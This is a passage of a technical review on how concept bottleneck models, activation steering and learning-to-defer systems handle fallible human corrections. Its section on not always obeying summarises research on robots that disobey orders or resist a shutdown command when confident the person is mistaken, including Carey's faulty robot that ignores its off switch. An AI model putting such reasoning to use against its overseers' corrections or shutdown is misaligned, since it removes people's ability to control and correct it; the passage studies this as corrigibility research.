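Lai and colleagues question whether models with less harm really make better use of corrections. They measure the change in loss for each correction, $\Delta\ell$, and average the rises and the falls separately:

$$H = \mathbb{E}[\max(\Delta\ell, 0)], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\max(-\Delta\ell, 0)].$$

The average loss after correction equals the average loss before it plus $H - G$, where $H$ is harm and $G$ is useful gain. $H$ counts every case that gets worse, while the harm $\eta$ used by Verghese and colleagues is a change in the average. In the earlier spur example, the ideal model has $H = 0.18$ and $G = 0.38$. Reducing its $H$ to zero would make its predictions worse on average.

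Corrections can do less harm to a model's predictions without the corrected predictions being any better. The model may respond less to corrections, and if it ignores them entirely, they can neither harm nor help. It may also start from worse predictions. Suppose corrections raise one model's average loss from 0.50 to 0.52 and leave another's at 0.60. Only the first model shows harm, but its predictions are better both before and after correction.

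Lai and colleagues tested this on three collections of breast ultrasound images. Their models predicted whether a lesion was malignant from six groups of expert-labelled concepts, such as its shape and margin. They compared training that minimises the average loss over the possible states of correction for each image with training that minimises the loss in the worst state. Both methods used the same starting predictions, so that the comparison covered only the responses to corrections. The table shows how much lower harm and useful gain were with worst-case training than with average-loss training when the training and test images came from the same collection.

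| Collection | Reduction in harm | Reduction in useful gain |
|---|---|---|
| Private250 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| BUSI647 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 |

The researchers trained on all seven combinations of the three collections and tested each on every collection, which gave 21 comparisons. In all 21, worst-case training removed some harm but more benefit, so the corrected predictions were worse. In a further analysis on Private250, they corrected two groups of concepts per case and then had software choose between the two methods. Corrections turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 1.6% of cases when the software chose the model with less harm, and in 3.2% when it chose the model with the lower loss.

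The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies would be. The models also predicted concepts poorly. On BUS-BRA, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate for every group of concepts. Where the models got most concepts right, it was no longer clear that worst-case training did more harm than good. A separate test on 146 reserved cases gave a result in the same direction, but was too small to settle the question.

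Lai and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment with the monotonic penalty. As before, the penalty lowered the largest partial harm in all 80 concept sets. But it also raised the average loss before, during and after correction in all 80, by about 0.005 after they adjusted the models' confidence. The harm fell by about 0.004, which was less than the starting loss rose. They could reduce the harm by the same amount without the penalty by shrinking an ordinary model's response to corrections to about an eighth of its size, and that model had a lower loss than the one trained with the penalty.

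One possible reason is that the penalty applies to individual pictures. After training, 83% of the remaining penalty came from steps that lowered the average loss, so it mostly discouraged corrections that helped on average but went badly on some pictures. Training directly on the loss of partly corrected cases had the opposite effect, lowering the loss after partial correction by 0.005 to 0.007 without reducing harm.

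Both studies treat every correction as true, so neither tests how its remedies work when people make mistakes. The penalty might be more useful with people who often make mistakes than these results suggest, because weakening the model's response to corrections also limits the damage from false ones, but it would reduce the influence of a careful radiologist as well.

### Giving the model its own answers

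Skirzyński and colleagues used a control to test whether accuracy falls because of the answers people give or because of how the model handles any correction. Software rounds the model's own probability for a concept to "present" or "absent" and enters that answer as if a person had given it. Nobody has disagreed with the model, so any change in the prediction comes from the replacement itself. In the worn cartilage example, the model's 0.4 becomes "absent", and the probability of severe arthritis drops sharply.

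The table gives some of their results for the robots selected for correction, averaged over different limits on the number of corrections.

| Model and concepts | Change in accuracy with its own answers | Change with true values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, complete list | 0.0 | +25.4 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding model, complete list | −16.4 | +18.0 | +34.4 |
| Probabilistic CBM, list with missing foot shapes | −17.7 | −6.7 | +11.0 |
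| CBM with automatically labelled concepts | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.4 |

The third row shows that a worse prediction can hide the benefit of true answers. Someone who gave only true answers would have lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. Replacing the model's values lowered it by 17.7 points, and using true answers instead of the model's own recovered 11 of those points.

In the last row, a model that matches pictures to text supplied the concept labels for training. Most of the loss occurred even though no concept value had changed, which Skirzyński and colleagues attribute to leakage. Using the true values made the result slightly worse still, perhaps because the model had learned different meanings for the concepts from the automatic labels. They found a similar fall on photographs of 25 bird species, where setting every concept to its labelled value lowered the accuracy of an automatically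 labelled CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%. That result comes from a single training run, without a reported own-answers control.

A model with a low leakage score can still fail this test. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) proposed scores for how much concept values reveal about the label and about each other. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a model that scored close to zero on both but lost six points when given its own answers. It predicted the label directly from the image and switched to the concepts only after someone made a correction.

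If we also have verified concept values, we can separate the model's faults from the person's. The last column of this table shows the results of applying the method to the ordinary CBM on the robot task. The simulated expert who was right 80% of the time corrected all seven concepts on the selected robots.

| Comparison | What the difference measures | Change in accuracy over all robots |
|---|---|---|
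| From the original prediction to the model's own answers | Information lost when a correction replaces the model's values | 0.0 |
| From its own answers to the true values | What this model gains from the truth | +7.5 |
| From the true values to the person's answers | The cost of the person's errors | −6.0 |

Only the last comparison concerns the person making the corrections. If the second is negative, the model handles true information badly, and even a person who made no mistakes would seem to make its predictions worse.

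The own-answers control can't detect this second problem. In the severity score example, the model's spur values are already "present" or "absent", so entering them again changes nothing. The prediction gets worse only when a true answer replaces a wrong one. The control can miss errors that cancel out for the same reason. Even if a model passes the control, a radiologist's accurate correction may make its diagnosis worse, so her reliability record should depend on whether she was right about the spur, not on whether the diagnosis improved.

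## Edits to activations that have no labelled concept

A radiologist can correct a model's value for "bone spur" only if someone built the model with a slot for it, and most neural networks have no such slot. A network that diagnoses x-rays passes each image through many layers, which produce long lists of numbers called activations, and then outputs a diagnosis. Language models produce text in much the same way. To change what such a model represents about a concept, a person has to work out which activations to change and then change them.

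One way to edit activations that have no labelled concept is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from the activations. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024), a person enters a value for the concept, and software changes the activations until the probe's output is close to that value. The rest of the network then computes a new prediction from the edited activations.

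Steering adds a fixed direction to a model's activations. To find a direction for joy, researchers typically average a language model's activations over joyful texts and subtract the average over other texts. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model writes makes joyful output more likely.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Nobody chooses the features in advance. A person or a language model names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An editor can then raise or lower the feature's activation.

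In a concept bottleneck model, the designers decide what each concept unit means and how far a correction moves it, so a person making corrections mainly risks misreading the image. Someone who edits activations without labelled concepts can also misjudge what an activation represents or how far to change it.

| Error | Example | Can a yes-or-no reliability model represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | A feature responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". An editor calls it "friendship" and lowers it to make a letter more formal, but it tracks misspellings. | Partly |
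| Wrong strength | An editor adds so much joy that the model writes joyful words whatever the question was. | No |
| Side effects | An editor adds sadness to a story, and the model's estimate of anger changes as well. | No |

If we measured the editor's sensitivity and specificity by comparing her answers about friendship with the presence of misspellings, her answers would look like guesses, and Bayes' rule would give them almost no weight. That would be correct, but the software could do it only if someone had found out what the feature tracks. The other two errors do not show up in her record, because she may have answered every question about the concept correctly.

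A more basic problem is that someone who steers a model towards joy is usually making a request rather than reporting that a text is joyful, so there is no true value to compare her input with.

### Names that don't fit

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways feature descriptions fail. A description may miss a spelling pattern or a topic that the activating texts share. The feature may respond to unrelated texts, in which case no name would fit. Or two features may divide one concept arbitrarily, so an editor who lowers one leaves the rest of the concept in place.

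Features have no known correct descriptions, so Kim and colleagues collected descriptions from three language models for each of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B and scored how well the descriptions agreed. If each model gives a single phrase, the score is 1 when all three phrases match and 1/3 when only two do. Of the work on activation edits, this method is the closest to the annotator models described earlier, but it weights every describer equally instead of estimating which ones are reliable. Kim and colleagues also warn that the models may agree because they share biases.

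*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* gives a rough figure for how often concept names fit. Its model adds a layer of named concepts to an existing network that matches pictures to text. GPT-4o was shown the pictures that most strongly activated each of 60 randomly chosen bird concepts, and it judged that the name matched in 67% of cases, compared with 31% for randomly chosen pictures. The researchers trained each concept to fit its name, so names given to features after training may well fit worse.

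An editor may not be able to predict what changing a feature will do, even with a good description of when it is active. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how closely their activity tracked the probability of the right answer across many prompts. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the prediction, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" to 0.403.

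Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their main results, but their wider tests are consistent with it. Across four pairings of a language model with an autoencoder, they predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. Predictions based on how the feature's activity varied with the answer got the direction right in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change.

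The first range is below 50% partly because of the scoring. The method used only the last position in the prompt, so it often predicted no effect for features that were active elsewhere, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. Software could still use gradients to show an editor the likely effect of a change before she makes it, because computing a gradient takes one extra pass through the model. The predictions are less reliable for large changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

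Probes can misread concepts too. Laguna and colleagues tested how often their probes ranked a picture that has the concept above one that doesn't, where guessing would score 50%. The probes scored 99% on animal pictures but 74% on chest x-rays. On the x-rays, moving an ordinary network's activations towards the true concept values did not improve its predictions, so even a radiologist who judged every concept correctly could have seen no benefit. The network may have relied little on those concepts. Corrections did help after the researchers retrained the later layers to make good use of them.

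### Strength as an implicit weight

The concept scores in the multimodal model have no fixed maximum, so software can't simply enter 1 for "present". In the ImageNet experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers instead added an offset to the score $I_c$ of each present concept:

$$I_c' = I_c + s\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a high score for that model (the 90th percentile of its positive scores) and $s$ is the strength. They tested three strengths on ImageNet and CUB. They also tried replacing all the scores with 1 for "present" and 0 for everything else.

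| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | Wrong predictions fixed | Right predictions spoiled | CUB accuracy | Wrong predictions fixed | Right predictions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – | 76.46% | – | – |
| $s = 0.5$ | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |
| $s = 1$ | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% |
| $s = 2$ | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% |
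| Replace all scores | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% |

The offsets used the same labels at every strength, so only the labels' weight changed, not their reliability. On ImageNet, raising the strength from 1 to 2 fixed hardly any more mistakes but turned more than twice as many correct predictions wrong. The weakest offset tested did best on both datasets, and a weaker one might have done better.

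These figures are probably too optimistic for a human corrector, mainly because the labels may hint at the right answer. An object detection program supplied them. For the training pictures, it looked only for concepts associated with each picture's true class. If the researchers labelled the test pictures the same way, the list of raised concepts gives a strong hint about the class. In a separate analysis on ImageNet, deleting the scores of all concepts the program had not looked for raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, almost as much as the best offset did. Wrong labels are a smaller concern, since people who checked a sample of the program's "present" labels found that about 91% were right.

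Shuffling the concepts, which did little harm on ImageNet, lowered accuracy on CUB from 76.46% to 53.54%, so scattered errors are not always harmless.

Strength acts as a weight for a simple reason, which is easiest to see in steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering with strength $m$ adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that a language model behaves according to a concept:

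$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \kappa m,$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the model and the direction. The probabilistic update has the same form. If a corrector is right with probability $r$ whether or not the concept is present, her answer of "present" adds $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$. The two changes are equal when

$$m = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

If a strength of 1 multiplies the odds by 4, a strength of 2 multiplies them by 16 and a strength of 3 by 64. These weights suit people who are right 80%, 94% and 98.5% of the time, respectively. An editor who raises the strength from 1 to 3 is therefore treating her judgment as far more reliable, even if she doesn't mean to.

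Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the model up to 128 answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, then asked whether it would say various statements. A version of the formula that also counts these examples predicted the model's average behaviour at new steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98. The formula failed at large strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some other models. Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the model's prior belief rather than as new evidence, but the arithmetic is the same.

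The probe method has a weight as well. Software looks for new activations $z'$ that minimise

$$\lambda\,L(z') + d(z, z'),$$

where $L$ measures the probe's disagreement with the person, $d$ is the distance from the original activations $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A large $\lambda$ makes the software follow the person closely. A small one keeps the activations near where they were.

For a linear probe, with squared distance and log loss for $L$, the probe's log-odds rise by $k(1-p')$ when the person says "present", where $p'$ is the probe's new probability and $k$ is proportional to $\lambda$. With $k = 10$, a probability of 0.20 rises to 0.75, the same change that Bayes' rule would give for a report from someone who is right 92% of the time. But a probability of 0.02 rises to 0.58, which corresponds to someone who is right 98.5% of the time. So for a fixed $k$, the person's implied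 accuracy is higher the more confidently the model's prediction contradicts her answer, whereas Bayes' rule would use the same accuracy each time. This helps if the model is overconfident and does harm if its confidence is justified.

Even a reliable editor can damage a model's output by steering it too strongly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) examines how steering affects a language model's ability to predict ordinary text. For small strengths, the loss rises roughly with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase in loss. The share of outputs that express the concept usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. At very large strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. The paper proves these patterns in simplified settings and reports them, with some exceptions,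 across eleven language models.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest edit strength at which the output is still sensible. Below that limit, one can choose the strength that best expresses the concept without raising the loss too much. If an editor is almost always right, her reliability may justify a strength above the limit. Her correction would then get too little weight, because a stronger edit would damage the rest of the text.

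### Uneven results and side effects

A steering edit can work on average and still have no effect on some inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Braun found that it was more reliable when the difference between the two examples in each pair used to find the direction was similar across pairs, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along that direction. People can check both conditions before using the edit.

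Results also vary between models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried three steering methods on up to 36 language models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. An editor can't assume that a steering strength that worked on one model will work on another.

The most detailed measurements of side effects come from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as being concise or refusing harmful requests, and tried to steer three language models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards each one. Another language model scored the outputs from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Steering reliably produced the intended change for 52 behaviours on two of the models and for 47 on the third.

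Successful steering directions also significantly affected an average of about 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The typical side effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Many side effects followed one pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse overall. An editor who asks for more initiative may therefore also get longer explanations.

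Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs like this in 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other. The covariance matrix in a stochastic CBM can't represent such a pair because covariance is the same in both directions, so software that used it to predict side effects would get at least one of the two wrong.

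Ong and colleagues also developed a method to forecast side effects without steering the model. For the large effects it flagged, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases. That is accurate enough to warn of side effects, but not to compensate for them automatically.

Steering can have beneficial side effects as well as harmful ones. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured 990 changes in areas that the steering was not meant to affect, of which 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, and made up 84% of the sum of the squared changes. The example in the table of errors comes from *Stories in Space* (2026), where steering a language model towards sadness also changed how much anger it attributed to a story.

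### Modelling the editor's error

None of these works models the editor's own error. Laguna and colleagues come closest to leaving room for it. They note that the value a person enters may be the true one or may "reflect the beliefs of the human subject". They also define how well a model responds to corrections as the average fall in loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim \pi}\bigl[\text{loss before the edit} - \text{loss after entering } c'\bigr],$$

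where $\pi$ describes how the entered values $c'$ arise. Nothing in this definition requires the values to be true. Someone could choose a $\pi$ in which the person misses three spurs in ten and reports a false one in 50 healthy knees, then retrain the model to do well under it. The later layers would probably learn to rely less on edits that are often wrong. The strategies that Laguna and colleagues compared differ in which concepts the person corrects, not in how often she is mistaken.

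A simpler way to start with steering would be to set the strength from the editor's record, using the formula for $m$ above. This would require verified answers to estimate $r$, and trial edits to measure $\kappa$ and find the range of strengths over which $\kappa$ stays constant. Because the formula describes average behaviour, the strength would still be too high for some inputs and too low for others.

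The editor's record also can't account for a wrong name. Suppose a feature's name has a 70% chance of being right, and an editor reads the named concept correctly 90% of the time. If the two are independent, she has only a 63% chance of moving the intended concept in the right direction. A second reader would catch some of her misreadings, because they differ from case to case. But if the name is wrong, every edit to that feature changes the wrong thing, however many readers agree.

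## Who decides which value stands

When a radiologist reports a spur to which the model had assigned a probability of 0.02, a probabilistic update can raise that probability to only 0.14, so the software still treats the spur as absent. The software's designers must decide whether to allow this. There are three basic arrangements for deciding which value stands.

| Arrangement | Value that stands | Mistakes that get through |
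|---|---|---|
| The person's value always stands | Hers | Her own |
| The model chooses when to ask her | Hers where it asks, the model's elsewhere | Those the model is confident about, because it doesn't ask |
| The model may discount her answer, even one it didn't ask for | A weighted combination | Good corrections that get too little weight |

Most work on CBMs uses the first arrangement. Researchers have also built a CBM that chooses when to ask. The main arguments about discounting an answer the model didn't ask for come from a different field, research on whether robots should obey orders.

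### A model that asks

Learning to defer means training a model to pass a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right than the model. Most such systems hand the whole decision to the person. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the idea to single concepts. An ordinary predictor for a yes-or-no concept chooses between "absent" and "present", but theirs has a third output, "defer". If "defer" scores highest, the software enters the person's answer as a hard override. The label predictor also has a "defer" output, so the person may have to name the bird as well.

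For each concept and for the label, the system pays a cost:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | 0 | 1 |
| The person answers | $\lambda$ | $1 + \lambda$ |

The deferral cost $\lambda$ is the price of the person's time, measured in mistakes. Suppose she is right about a concept with probability $a$, and the model's likelier value is right with probability $m$. Answering then costs $1 - m$ on average and deferring costs $\lambda + 1 - a$, so the model should ask her when

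$$a > m + \lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the earlier condition for an override to improve a yes-or-no answer. When a model is 60% sure of a spur, it is worth asking a radiologist who is right 80% of the time if $\lambda$ is 0.1, but not if $\lambda$ is 0.3.

Software can't easily minimise a count of mistakes, so training uses a smoother loss. Without a deferral cost, the loss for one concept in one picture is

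$$-\log s_{\text{true}} - [\text{person right}]\,\log s_{\text{defer}},$$

where the three outputs $s$ are probabilities that add up to 1, and the bracket is 1 if the person's answer was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for giving the true value. The second rewards it for deferring on pictures that the person got right. Over many knees like the one above, the average loss is lowest when "present", "absent" and "defer" are in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.8. That makes the outputs 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, so the model asks.

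When there is a deferral cost, the second term is weighted by $1 - \lambda$. If the person was wrong, the loss also includes $-\lambda \log s$ for each of the two ordinary answers. Minimizing the loss again gives exactly the rule $a > m + \lambda$.

Pugnana and colleagues prove that their loss is consistent, meaning that any model that minimises it also minimises the average penalty for mistakes and deferrals. The total loss is a sum of losses already known to be consistent, and minimising the sum minimises each of them if no two share parameters. The guarantee therefore requires that the concept and label predictors be trained independently and that the concept predictors share no parameters. Image models normally share most of their layers, so the researchers first trained a shared network, froze it, and trained a small separate predictor for each concept. The result also assumes independent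 concepts (Pugnana, 2025, *Paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025*).

The theorem assumes a perfectly trained model, which no real training run guarantees. The cost in the theorem also weights every concept equally, so a mistake about eye colour counts as much as a mistake about the one feature that separates two species. The model may therefore use a person's time on concepts that hardly affect the label.

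### Experiments with fallible people

The first experiment used artificial data and a simulated person who was always right. When $\lambda$ was below 0.05, the system left every label to this person. At 0.15, it supplied about 83% of the labels itself and was still more accurate than an ordinary CBM.

The second experiment used 10,000 small photographs with labels from real people, who sometimes made mistakes. The concepts were too broad to tell a deer from a cat. No human answers existed for the concepts, so the researchers assumed that people always got them right. With no penalty for deferring, the model was 98.4% accurate and passed about 18% of the labels to a person. Accuracy was 91.9% when the model could defer only labels and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts. Raising the penalty $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowered the accuracy of the model that could defer both to 82.9%.

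The bird experiment reversed the assumption, so the simulated person always knew the species but could be wrong about the concepts. The person's answers about concepts were random, based on the certainty marks in CUB. A model that could defer only the species did about as well as one that could also defer concepts, and concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%. At the lowest deferral costs, both models were almost perfect, but only because they passed nearly every bird to a person who always knew the species.

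Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring concepts to people who may get them wrong has no advantage, which is broader than their result supports. Under the rule $a > m + \lambda$, deferring to a fallible person can still be the better choice for any concept that she labels more accurately than the model does. This model already labelled most of the bird concepts well, so deferring could improve little. The simulated person may also have been less accurate than a real one, because it is hard to turn "probably" into a number.

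Concept deferral can still help, as it did with a picture of a sparrow partly covered by grass. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the model deferred five of its 112 concepts, and the person's answers led it to name the right species instead of a wrong one. On other pictures, the simulated person was wrong about concepts that the photograph didn't show, such as the upper tail. Learning to defer should reduce requests about such concepts, because it takes the person's accuracy into account, but it didn't eliminate them.

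Pugnana and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the models perform well "at the cost of deferring more to humans", but changed this in the published abstract to "by deferring only when needed". The experiments fit the preprint's wording better, since accuracy fell as the penalty for asking a human increased.

### What deferral leaves out

The method learns the habits of one person. It applies the same penalty $\lambda$ to asking about a wing colour as to asking about a species, though the colour is usually easier to give. Because it treats concepts as independent, an answer about the belly doesn't affect whether the person is asked about the breast. Training needs the true value of every concept and that person's answer for it, which means 112 answers per picture for the usual bird concepts. A hospital that hired a new radiologist would have to collect her answers and train the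 "defer" outputs again.

Work on deferring whole decisions has eased some of these limits. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that needs no deferral training. It lists the labels that remain plausible for a picture and picks the expert best at telling them apart. The method needed up to 91.3% fewer labelled examples per expert. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that learns, while in use, which of several groups of annotators to ask.

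People also get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They trained a deferral rule to follow such changes and tested it on photographs, with simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The rule was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning each person's usual pattern in training. The rule can also use feedback on whether recent answers were right, but only for cases it deferred, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no feedback to show when she has recovered.

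A deferring model also has no rule for handling an answer it didn't request. If the model is wrongly confident that a knee has no spur, it won't request a radiologist's input, so a radiologist who notices the spur has to volunteer a correction. The software must then either accept her value or weigh it against the model's prediction.

Even when a system asks for an expert's answer, it can adjust that answer before using it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pays for answers and then corrects them. For instance, if a forecaster is always two degrees too high, the software can make the forecasts useful by subtracting two degrees. On four test series, the system had a lower total of squared error and fees than seven methods that used the answers as given. However, the experts were simulated sources and forecasting programs, and the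 system learned the true outcome after every prediction, whereas a hospital seldom learns the truth about every spur.

*DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a picture's concept values to choose between the model's label, a person's label and a combination of the two. Its simulated people got 10% to 50% of the labels wrong. The basic training rule selects the combination only for pictures that both the model and the person got wrong. This seems a poor way to learn when combining helps, though the researchers also describe a softer version of the rule.

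### The argument for not always obeying

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot designed to do what is best for a person but given only uncertain information about what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The table gives the robot's own estimate of the average result.

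| What the robot does | Robot 60% sure the action is good | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2 | 9 |
| Waits for a person who is always right | 6 | 9.5 |
| Waits for a person who is right 80% of the time | 4 | 7.5 |
| Waits for a person who is right 60% of the time | 2 | 5.5 |

A robot with any doubt gains by waiting for a person who never errs. If she sometimes errs, the robot in this example gains only when her probability of being right exceeds its own confidence, which is the deferral rule with $\lambda = 0$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and reach a similar conclusion. The case for waiting gets stronger as the robot's uncertainty grows, and weaker as the person's decisions become more random. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool should not offer the child an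 off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a person who gives a robot one order after another. Their argument has five premises, the last of which they later drop:

1. The robot's only aim is to get the person what she values.
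2. She knows what that is, and the robot doesn't.
3. Her orders give the robot information about it.
4. She sometimes gives an order that isn't the best one for her.
5. The robot has the right model of what she might value and how she errs.

By premises 2 and 3, the robot can use all of the person's orders so far to estimate what she values. By premise 4, the latest order may be a mistake that the robot can detect from the earlier ones. If premise 5 holds, acting on the estimate is never worse on average than obeying, and it is better whenever the two policies differ. The robot gains this advantage only if it sometimes disobeys. If she never made mistakes, obeying every order would be best.

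The more often a person makes mistakes, the more a robot can eventually gain by disobeying her, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants. So even a perfectly designed robot has less reason to disobey someone it has little experience with.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Premise 5 is the weakest. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot choosing among ten actions whose value to the person depended on ten features. When they left some features out of the robot's model, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, it became more obedient and still ended up doing better than the one that always obeyed. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

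They also propose a check in which the robot obeys for a trial period and records how often its own method, given only a single order, would have followed that order. If the robot's model is good, the method should nearly always follow the order. If it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. A trial of ten orders improved results for robots with missing features and barely worsened them for the others.

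*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a mistake in the robot's design can do. In its example, a programming error reverses a sign in one robot in ten. Half of these faulty robots take an action that leaves the person worse off by 50, because they calculate that it is worth a great deal to her. That is a loss of 2.5 averaged over all robots, while the most she can gain from any robot is 2. If the robot can decide whether to obey a shutdown command, the command doesn't help, because the faulty robot is certain that she is mistaken. If the command always works, she can gain 0.9 on average.

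The trial period can miss such faults too. Carey describes a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the person choose that action every time, predicts her orders perfectly, passes the check, and then always performs the bad version. Carey prefers a small, separately verified piece of code that carries out a shutdown command even when the rest of the system is wrong.

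A robot may also remain unsure of a person's goal after watching them act without mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if the same action is best under two possible goals, seeing the person take it can't make the robot certain which goal they have.

### From orders to concept values

These papers discuss orders and shutdown, but none discusses concept corrections. Applying them to a CBM is therefore an inference, and some parts of the argument apply better than others.

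A person has special authority about what she wants, but not about whether a knee has a spur. Premise 2 therefore fails for concepts, since neither the radiologist nor the model knows the answer for certain. This makes it easier to justify discounting a concept correction than an order. But a robot can learn someone's lasting preferences from many orders, an advantage the software mostly lacks because every x-ray has its own true value. From past corrections, the software can learn how reliable the radiologist is, but almost nothing about the next knee.

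The objection to premise 5 applies fully. An overconfident concept predictor gives a correction the least weight where the radiologist's help would be most valuable. The model in the sparrow experiment, which had learned "crested head" from labels for brown crowns, closely resembles Carey's confused robot. Suppose a hospital uses labels with the same fault to test a system that discounts corrections. The test would count people's accurate corrections as mistakes, so the system would pass even though it rejected them.

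Carey worries about a robot that finds a way around its off switch. A CBM is less dangerous than the robots in these papers in this respect, because an image classifier can't stop a radiologist from writing down her own diagnosis.

### Middle courses

A designer has options besides always obeying corrections and freely discounting them. To compare some, take the 1,000 knees from the earlier example, each with a model value of 0.02, and a radiologist with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. If the model is calibrated, 20 of these knees have a spur. If it is overconfident, suppose 200 do. The table shows how many of her reports would change the concept to "present" under each option.

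| What happens to her reports | Calibrated model: real spurs | Calibrated model: false alarms | Overconfident model: real spurs | Overconfident model: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update discounts them all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All of them stand | 16 | 98 | 160 | 80 |
| They stand if a second radiologist agrees | 13 | 10 | 128 | 8 |

Software could discount the model's stated confidence by capping it. With a cap of 88%, this radiologist's report of a spur would always raise the value above one half. If the model is overconfident, the cap keeps its confidence from overriding correct reports, and in the second case it would recover 160 spurs. If the model is calibrated, the cap would recover 16 spurs but add 98 false alarms. With a milder cap of 95%, the value after her report would be 0.30 instead of 0.14, so the cap would affect the prediction less, whether her report is right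 or wrong.

A trial period is another way to limit discounting. The hospital could let every correction stand at first, record what the update would have done, and allow discounting only if verified cases showed that most of the corrections it would have rejected were mistakes. This would catch a badly calibrated model before it does any harm, but it would require an audit and leave human errors uncorrected for several months.

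**Asking for confirmation.** When a report conflicts sharply with the model's value, the software can ask whether the radiologist meant it. This catches slips. If 20 of the 98 false alarms were wrong clicks, she would withdraw nearly all of those but confirm the other 78, where she does think she sees a spur. This adds 114 questions per 1,000 knees and may lose some corrections, because she can infer from the question that the model disagrees, which could anchor her on its value. A neutral question, such as "You entered 'present'. Is that right?", would put less pressure on her if the software also asked it after a random sample of her other answers.

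A second radiologist catches misreadings as well as slips. In the table, requiring both radiologists to report a spur removes about 90% of the false alarms and keeps four fifths of the spurs that the first radiologist found, whether or not the model is calibrated. This requires a second reading of 114 knees if the model is calibrated and 240 if it isn't. The figures assume that the two radiologists make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both look at the same poor image. The second radiologist must also work without seeing the first one's answer.

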